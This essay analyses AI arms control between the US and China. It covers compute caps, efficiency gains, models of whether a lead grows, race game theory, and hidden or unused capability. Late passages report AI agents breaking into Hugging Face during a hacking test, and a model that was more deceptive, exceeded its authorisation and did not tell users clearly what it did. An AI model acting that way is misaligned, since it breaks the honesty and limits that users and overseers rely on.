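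Stealing a company's research, or even shutting down many companies, would hurt a state without disarming it. Cyber capability would be Mazarr's threshold between nuclear powers only if an attack could do something like stop the order to retaliate from reaching the victim's surviving missiles and submarines. Wohlstetter listed receiving that order as one of his six requirements for a retaliatory force. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy simulated a military command network.

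## How steady progress wears out an agreed balance

Ordinary progress could make a limit on AI useless without anyone breaking it. If training an equally good model takes a third as much compute each year, then after two years the same amount of compute can train a model that would have needed nine times as much at the start. Diplomats would also struggle to know when to act, because a dangerous new ability may arrive with no outward sign. The premise that AI changes faster than agreements do combines these two problems.

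### No equivalent of the 1949 air filters

The Soviet Union secretly tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949, and within weeks American and British weather aircraft had picked up radioactive particles from it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would be harder to detect. It argues that rival states would probably not have enough intelligence on one another to tell when one of them had reached that point, or when AI systems had started to improve themselves in a lasting loop.

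A bomb test is a single physical event that sends debris across borders, whereas training a model produces a file on a company's computers. Even people who can examine the model may reach different results, as OpenAI and Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra. Some senior American officials also doubted the debris that filters collected from the first Soviet bomb test, and refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw other intelligence.

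The closest substitute for the filters is statistical analysis of benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's capability index, tested whether combined scores would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. In simulated data, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Such an alarm could justify a closer look but not an accusation, and it would miss any model that a rival kept from outside testers.

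The missing signal matters less if there is no threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that progress may be continuous, so that a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead of a rival, rather than one, to dominate it. A government that overlooked one step would then lose little, as long as it kept track of the overall lead. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) warns that governments may discover a threshold only after passing it, and advises them to act early. Both views could be right if general ability improves continuously but a particular ability, such as cyber attack, has a threshold.

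### What a lag of a few months is worth

The size of a lead depends on how fast capability grows. If capability on some measure doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times the follower's capability on that measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's time horizon as doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. The table uses the rounder figures of seven and four months for T, and values of L within the range of lags estimated for China.

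| Lag | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |

If progress speeds up, the leader's advantage can grow even while the follower stays the same number of months behind. If capability doubles at a constant rate, the ratio between the two stays the same but the absolute difference grows. Suppose the leader's models can do two-hour tasks, the follower's can do one-hour tasks, and both task lengths double every four months. A year later, they can do 16-hour and eight-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from one hour to eight.

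For a fixed obstacle, the lag matters more than the ratio. Suppose breaking into a certain network takes ten hours of skilled work. The leader's models will be able to do this four months before the follower's, and during that time only the leader can break in, unless the defenders improve the network first.

Estimates of a rival's strength also go out of date quickly. If capability doubles every four months, an estimate that is accurate today will be too low by a factor of four in eight months. If negotiators took that long to agree on each side's position, they would be describing a balance that no longer existed.

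### How fast a compute cap would loosen

Researchers define effective compute as actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a cap of C operations allows C × g^t of effective compute after t years. Threefold annual improvement gives nine times the original amount after two years, and sixfold gives 36 times.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two to six, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues arrived at about six. They used families of models from Meta to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the methods stay the same, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates and gives its author's guess of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress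 Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16 or 60, depending on how it averages the data, and settles on 20 as an overall expectation. The newest figure, Tadepalli's, is about 2.5. It pools four estimates and puts half the weight on the cost of running models rather than training them.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range given | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years |
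|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 36 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 100 times |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 400 times |

The ranges have different confidence levels, but they overlap so much that nobody could write a reliable number into a treaty. The main problem is a lack of data, because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. MIRI's full post gives yearly gains of between twofold and about 30,000-fold at individual capability levels. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable, but still predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

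The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers find ways to match an existing level of capability with less compute. They do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. A cap on training would rule out new, larger models to learn from, although any trained before the agreement would still exist. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to what someone could do on a small, hidden cluster than to how good the best permitted models would become.

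A cap on training compute would slow the progress of the best models without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were held constant, they would expect about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). By the central estimates, two years under a fixed cap would produce roughly as much progress as 13 months without one.

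A cap might hold back the frontier more than that. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period their data cover. Their main results rest on one benchmark and on data that end in March 2025. Epoch AI observes that models later improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

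Some efficiency gains may also depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that training methods became about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade at the scale of recent large models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ operations. If so, a lower cap on compute would also reduce the benefit of modern methods. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the estimate for large models is extrapolated across five more powers of ten.

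### Multiple warheads and the seven years to SALT II

SALT I's freeze on launchers had a similar weakness, since both sides could still put more warheads on each missile. SALT II, signed seven years later, limited launchers for missiles with multiple warheads.

Replacing one warhead with ten over seven years is an average increase of 39 per cent a year. If AI efficiency improved threefold every year, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow 2,187-fold over the same period. These figures are not directly comparable, because a thousand times the effective compute does not make a model a thousand times as capable. Still, negotiations at a pace that was awkward for missiles would be far too slow for a fixed compute cap.

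The warhead problem came partly from slow diplomacy and partly from a gap that negotiators knowingly left in SALT I. They knew about it because the United States had begun deploying these missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement. AI negotiators can already see a comparable gap. A cap on training does not limit how long a finished model runs, and Barnett warns that running a model for longer could raise its capabilities to dangerous levels. AISI has already seen some of this effect in simulated cyber attacks.

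Better algorithms need not upset the balance the way multiple-warhead missiles did by endangering both sides' silos. If both rivals' effective compute triples, the ratio between them stays the same, and the agreement mainly fails to limit the overall danger. The balance shifts if one side improves faster, or if a particular AI capability becomes strong enough for one side to defeat the other's defences.

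### Keeping a limit up to date

Negotiators could write a cap that tightens on a schedule. If they expected threefold gains each year, they could start at 10²⁶ operations and divide the limit by three annually, reaching about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. The schedule depends on a good forecast. If the true annual gain were tenfold, the cap after three years would allow 37 times the intended effective compute. If it were only twofold, the cap would allow less than a third of the intended amount, and developers would have grounds to complain.

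A falling cap also needs wider monitoring, because the number of data centres that could break it keeps growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start. It adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together with threefold yearly efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of 3.9 a year. After five years, a $100 million training run would cost about $110,000. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if algorithmic progress continues unchecked, for instance once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

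One schedule may not suit both rivals. Mertens and colleagues found that some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others, even after accounting for developer and release date. Under an equal compute cap, a state that secretly discovered a better method could gain on its rival without installing extra chips that inspectors could find.

Frequent revision requires less forecasting. If the cap were reviewed every six months, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between reviews with threefold annual gains, and by about 2.4 with sixfold gains. But the reviewers would need recent figures on training compute and test results from both countries, and the power to change the cap without a new treaty. Regular exchanges of data are plausible, since SALT II required them. Agreement on a lower cap is harder, because the side that benefits from a loose one can block any change.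 The two governments could prevent this by making the cap tighten automatically unless both voted to relax it.

The rival states could instead limit the rate of growth, for example by letting each side increase its largest training run by no more than a set percentage a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold. Even if the states limited compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute would still grow sixfold. To limit that growth to twofold, both sides would have to cut the compute used in their largest runs by a third every year.

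Equal growth limits would also preserve the leader's advantage. If capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability. If both sides slowed to one doubling a year, the follower would still have half, but it would need twelve months instead of four to reach the leader's current level. The follower would have reason to demand faster growth than the leader until it caught up, and the leader might refuse.

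Limits on compute growth would not control efficiency gains. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if several disappeared into a secret project. But states may refuse access to classified programmes, and researchers may move to countries that do not cooperate. Restricting human researchers would also achieve far less if AI systems could do the research.

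## Whether a small lead grows or shrinks

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better AI speeds up that work enough, a country that is slightly ahead of its rival will improve faster, and its lead will grow. This would be increasing returns, where more AI capability raises the proportional rate at which capability grows. Whether a small lead grows depends on how strong this effect is and how much the follower can copy.

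### Two rivals on the same path

Let A be a country's AI capability, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^φ

where k sets the overall speed and φ (phi) sets how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. The proportional growth rate is then k × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises, so the leader grows by a smaller percentage than the follower and the ratio between them shrinks. If φ is exactly 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays the same. If φ is above 1, the leader grows by a larger percentage and the ratio widens.

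The table is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, the follower is four months behind, and the leader starts with 1.17 times the follower's capability.

| Time since start | Ratio if φ = 0.5 | Ratio if φ = 1 | Ratio if φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 20 months | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 23 months | 1.11 | 1.17 | 5 |

The follower stays exactly four months behind in every column, because it follows the same path as the leader and reaches each level four months later. When φ is 2, the leader's capability diverges, meaning that it goes to infinity by a definite date, which is month 24 here. The ratio before then is

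1 + lag / (time left before the leader's capability diverges)

A four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.17 with 24 months left, 2 with four months left and 5 with one month left. The United States could therefore pull far ahead in capability even if China's lag stayed at the roughly seven months that Epoch AI estimated for 2023–2025.

Both φ and the ratio depend on how one measures capability. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year since September 2024, which corresponds to a φ of 0. METR's time horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals, which corresponds to a φ of 1. The two measures describe much the same progress, but if one rival stayed the same length of time behind the other, the ratio between them would shrink on the index and stay constant on the time horizon. Without an agreed unit, two governments could disagree about whether a lead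 was growing even if they agreed on all the test results.

### Why growth would meet limits first

AI capability cannot grow to infinity, so it would probably leave the φ = 2 path well before month 24. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights the generation time, which is how long AI takes to produce an improved successor. Capability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if each generation doubles capability and the generations take four months, two months, one month and so on, infinitely many fit into eight months. But if developers always need at least two weeks to train and test a new model, growth settles at one doubling every two weeks.

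The ratio between the rivals' capabilities would then stop growing, but it could already be enormous. A follower four months behind would be about eight doublings behind, so the leader would be about 256 times as capable.

Growth might also speed up only temporarily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such episodes growth spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's potential, improving the program can at most double its speed.

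A spurt in capability would widen a lead and then narrow it again. If the spurt multiplied capability by ten over three months, and the follower began the same spurt four months after the leader, the leader would be ten times as capable for one month, and the follower would close the gap over the next three. The leader might be tempted to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

### What the follower can copy

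So far the two rivals have learned nothing from each other. Now suppose the follower also gains a share δ (delta) of the gap each month by copying:

follower's growth = k × F^φ + δ × (L − F)

where L is the leader's capability and F is the follower's. When the two are nearly equal, the ratio moves back towards 1 only if

δ > (φ − 1) × the leader's proportional growth rate

The right-hand side is the leader's advantage from being ahead, and δ is the follower's advantage from having someone to copy. If φ is 1 or less, any copying restores parity. If φ is 2, the follower must close more than 4 per cent of the gap each month when 24 months are left, 25 per cent when four months are left and 100 per cent when one month is left. No fixed rate of copying can preserve parity indefinitely if φ stays above 1.

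Publication raises δ because researchers elsewhere can use a method once they read about it. Companies also learn by hiring each other's staff. Stanford HAI found four American companies within 25 points of one another on Arena in March 2026, so none had turned an early lead into a large one. That is some evidence of strong diffusion, although the companies also had similar access to chips and money.

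Open weights are an even more direct way to learn from a rival, but followers may be learning less from them than before. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead over the best open one in Arena ratings grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. Percentages of these ratings mean little, but the later figure implies that the closed model wins about 57 per cent of head-to-head votes, up from close to half. American developers can also study China's mostly open models more easily than Chinese developers can study the mostly closed American ones, so open weights may help the United States, the leader, more than China.

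China can also learn from closed American models by training on their answers, which is called distillation. An American company can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model for internal use. Espionage could close most of the gap at once if the thief obtained the weights and had enough chips to run them. But the weights do not contain the methods for training the next model, so the gap could open again unless the thief also learned those methods. Secrecy lowers δ, but it also makes it harder for a company's own researchers to learn from people elsewhere.

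Export controls on chips mainly slow the follower's own growth. Suppose φ is 1, the leader's capability doubles every four months, and the follower's would double every six months without copying. If the follower also closes 10 per cent of the gap each month by copying, it settles at about 63 per cent of the leader's capability; if it closes 5 per cent, it settles at about 46 per cent. The controls then keep the follower behind by a constant proportion, which could still be a stable balance.

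A shortage of chips can also make copied methods less useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as a developer has the training compute to exploit them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. A leader with 100 units of each has a capability of 10,000. A follower that copied every algorithm but had only 50 units of compute would reach 2,500, a quarter of the leader's level. If capability were simply A × T, the follower would reach half. The real disadvantage may be smaller, because developers may have found methods that suit large training runs only because they kept making their runs larger, and a country short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work with less compute.

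### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the recent evidence on φ comes from AI companies, especially Anthropic. Its R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

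To build the index, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore reported the result itself and used its own product to do the grading. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models. But the index measures AI's share of the work, not how fast the work goes.

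Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup is more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's risk report for August described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with the 26 per cent figure, since making 26 per cent of a project instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged would make the project only about 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI made 80 per cent of it instantaneous, the project would be only five times as fast, because the other 20 per cent would take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, for example, that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

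Companies may misjudge their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, cites evidence that surveys like the one Anthropic used rarely give well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor, and says this outcome is not inevitable. The Decoder reports that the company still considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trend so far.

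Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether φ is above 1, that is, whether the growth of algorithmic efficiency would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Past discoveries alone are unlikely to have this effect, because new ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI would have to contribute enough to research to overcome that growing difficulty.

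Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capability index
3. the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7

They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, or about 9 per cent more productive per point. At 15 per cent a point, they would be about nine times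 as productive.

By this estimate φ is below 1, but the margin is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as an Epoch AI author guessed, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the figure from the survey. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be worth only about 4 per cent a point, below either threshold. But they expect the benefit of each point to rise as AI becomes more useful in research. In METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

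Much also depends on whether AI research can speed up without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software while hardware stays fixed. If such a loop is possible, a shortage of chips would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly, and a government that counted its rival's chips could miss the change.

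The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand without adding chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Progress would still accelerate if clever planning could replace most experiments, but not if every good idea needed a large test. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be a better but expensive test.

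Compute will not stay fixed in practice. A company with better AI can earn more, attract more investment and buy more chips, so the leader could pull further ahead even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop along with the technical one. In the paper's simple simulation, growth diverges within six years with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere. The paper also finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Full automation is a large assumption, though, since Anthropic has not reported it in any part of its research.

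Progress might also accelerate only in some subjects. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. Success at breaking into a network is also easy to check, so cyber ability might accelerate while planning or biology did not. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI needs slow, expensive contact with the real world to become good at solving real-world problems. If so, an isolated data centre could not quickly produce AI that was better than people at everything.

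### A race in which second place is worth nothing

Rivals may race even if φ is below 1, as long as they believe that the winner will take everything. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this model means AI that can do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and is worth V, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the state that comes second keeps a share S of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

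first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares coming first with coming second. If S is close to zero, as Tan assumes, a state prefers to come first whenever V is above I/π, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

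With invented values of 10 for I, 0.5 for π and 100 for D, the region runs from 20 to 120. If V is 60, coming first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so each state hurries to deploy even though both would get 0 if neither did. If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter deployment, and it widens the region.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's comparison, because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive. The greater the damage from retaliation, D, the more valuable the prize must be to justify an attack. With the same numbers, but with π now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the prize must be worth 120 when D is 100 and 1,020 when D is 1,000.

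Tan's result requires each state to believe that its rival will deploy soon regardless of what the state itself does. Tan mentions an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can still choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of coming first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so a state cannot simply take its rival's conduct as given.

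Reliable evidence that a rival is years from deployment removes the reason to hurry, but evidence that it is about to deploy could push the weaker state into releasing an unsafe system first. A government's confidence in its own safety work can also add to the pressure to deploy first. If D is 100 and a government thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, it sees an extra benefit of 10 in coming first. That covers the entire cost of deployment in the example, so the government would want to come first even if the prize were worth almost nothing.

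The result changes if second place keeps a large enough share of the value. The table uses the original numbers, with D at 100.

| Share kept by second place | States hurry to deploy if V is above | Deployment is worthwhile if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 20% | 33 | 150 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 45.5% | 220 | 220 |

As the share rises, the states wait for a more valuable prize before they hurry. But the winner also keeps less, so deployment needs a larger prize to be worthwhile. The region closes only when the share reaches

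(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This is about 45 per cent in the example and 49.5 per cent if D is 1,000. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its gains, but a state that expected to dominate the world might not honour it.

Second place could also keep its value without an agreement. If φ is below 1 or the follower can copy quickly, a state that comes second may soon have AI nearly as good as the winner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination, and point out that without such domination the losers may eventually catch up. Tan's model rules this out by assuming that AGI lets the winner dominate in every field. It also assumes that the loser has no credible second strike, even though both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

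## Abilities a state has and abilities it can use

AI takes time to turn into power, because a trained model gives a state no power until someone runs it on a task that matters. Tan's model leaves out this delay and assumes that AGI gives a state dominance as soon as the state deploys it. Latent power is capability a state could bring into use but has not yet put to work, while fielded power is capability already built into working forces, agencies and firms. To turn latent power into fielded power, a state needs a trained model, tools and prompts that bring out the model's ability, enough compute to run many copies, access to the model, organisations that have adapted their work to it, and enough tested use to rely on it. A rival can overestimate or underestimate the state's progress on each of these.

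### Models kept inside the company

A rival may not know that a model exists. In March 2026 a data leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos model about two weeks before the company announced it. By then, Anthropic had been testing the model internally and with a very small group of outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a draft blog post that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

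In August Anthropic disclosed another model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were already using it heavily for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks. Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A foreign government that judged Anthropic by its products would have missed this work.

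Other models become known through accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the break-in involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named and has since deactivated.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less often on hard tasks than its predecessor but was more deceptive in internal tests. It also did not reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users clearly what it had done. Cancelling a release does not delete a model, so a rival could not safely assume that the United States lacked GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities.

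Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the usual estimates that China lags by four to nine months would compare only released models. The true gap could be wider, or it could be narrower if Chinese developers are also holding models back.

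### One model, two scores

A rival that can test a model may still not learn how capable it is, because the model's performance depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model a task, records its work and carries out the actions it chooses.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories to fit in its working memory.

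The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because it gives every model the same simple interface. A military planner would care more about the Provider Adapter score, since an enemy would presumably use whatever tools worked best.

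OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in late July. ARC Prize's usual harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings and raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score and sells the service that includes these settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the explanation credible.

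People who rely on published scores can easily compare results from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still far above Sol's score.

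An estimate of a model's abilities can therefore become too low even if no one trains a new model. A state can estimate a rival model's abilities better if it has the weights, because it can then try its own tools on the model for as long as it likes. This favours American testers, because most leading Chinese models have open weights.

### Chips that are busy and models that are off limits

A state that wants to attack thousands of networks or analyse large amounts of intelligence needs to run many copies of a model at once. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. If each copy of a model needed eight GPUs (an invented figure), the country could run 625,000 copies. But most of these chips are already used for other work and belong to private companies.

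Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. Suppose the United States has 16 times as many chips as China but can redirect only 1 per cent of them in the first week of a crisis. If China can redirect 16 per cent, the two have the same number of chips available that week, which a treaty inspector could not learn from an accurate count of every chip.

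A government may also be unable to use the best model in its own country. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk even as Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. In September the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A rival would have overestimated the American armed forces if it assumed they had Mythos because an American company had built it. Relying on the ban would also have been unwise, because the Pentagon could lift it much faster than anyone could train another model.

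China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to speed the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to its armed forces. It could give them quicker access than the US armed forces have, but the policy's existence is not evidence of how well it works.

### Getting an organisation to use it

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that the US military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that was at the frontier when certification began could be three doublings behind a year later, when the newest models would handle tasks eight times as long.

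The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead in putting AI to use. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures are limited evidence, because many of the downloads were outside China, most industrial robots do not need a frontier model, and a popular chatbot may do little for an army. The United States used a frontier model, Claude, in military operations in Iran, but this does not show how widely its armed forces used it. Comparing the two countries properly would require asking firms and military units in both the same questions about what work they had handed over to AI.

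Tested use matters because a capable model can still be a bad tool. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released to customers would be serious in a military unit, where a commander needs an agent to attack only the permitted target and report truthfully what it did. A cautious government would not deploy such a model, but one that expected to lose a war might, so its rival would have to guess its tolerance for accidents as well as its technology.

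### Virtual arsenals

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. Japan has an advanced nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium, and many analysts think it could make a bomb fairly quickly if it chose to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time did not include the work of building a reliable warhead and fitting it to a missile, just as the release date of an AI model does not account for most of the work of putting it to use.

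In the 1990s Mazarr proposed using latency as a form of arms control. Under his idea of "virtual arsenals", the nuclear powers would give up ready-to-use weapons but keep the means to reassemble them. No state could launch a surprise nuclear attack within minutes. Deterrence would rest on the ability to rebuild, since a state that cheated would know that its rivals could rebuild too.

In a 2009 essay in *Daedalus*, Schelling imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which many states kept plans to rebuild them at short notice and to attack one another's facilities first. In a serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding, which could set off a race.

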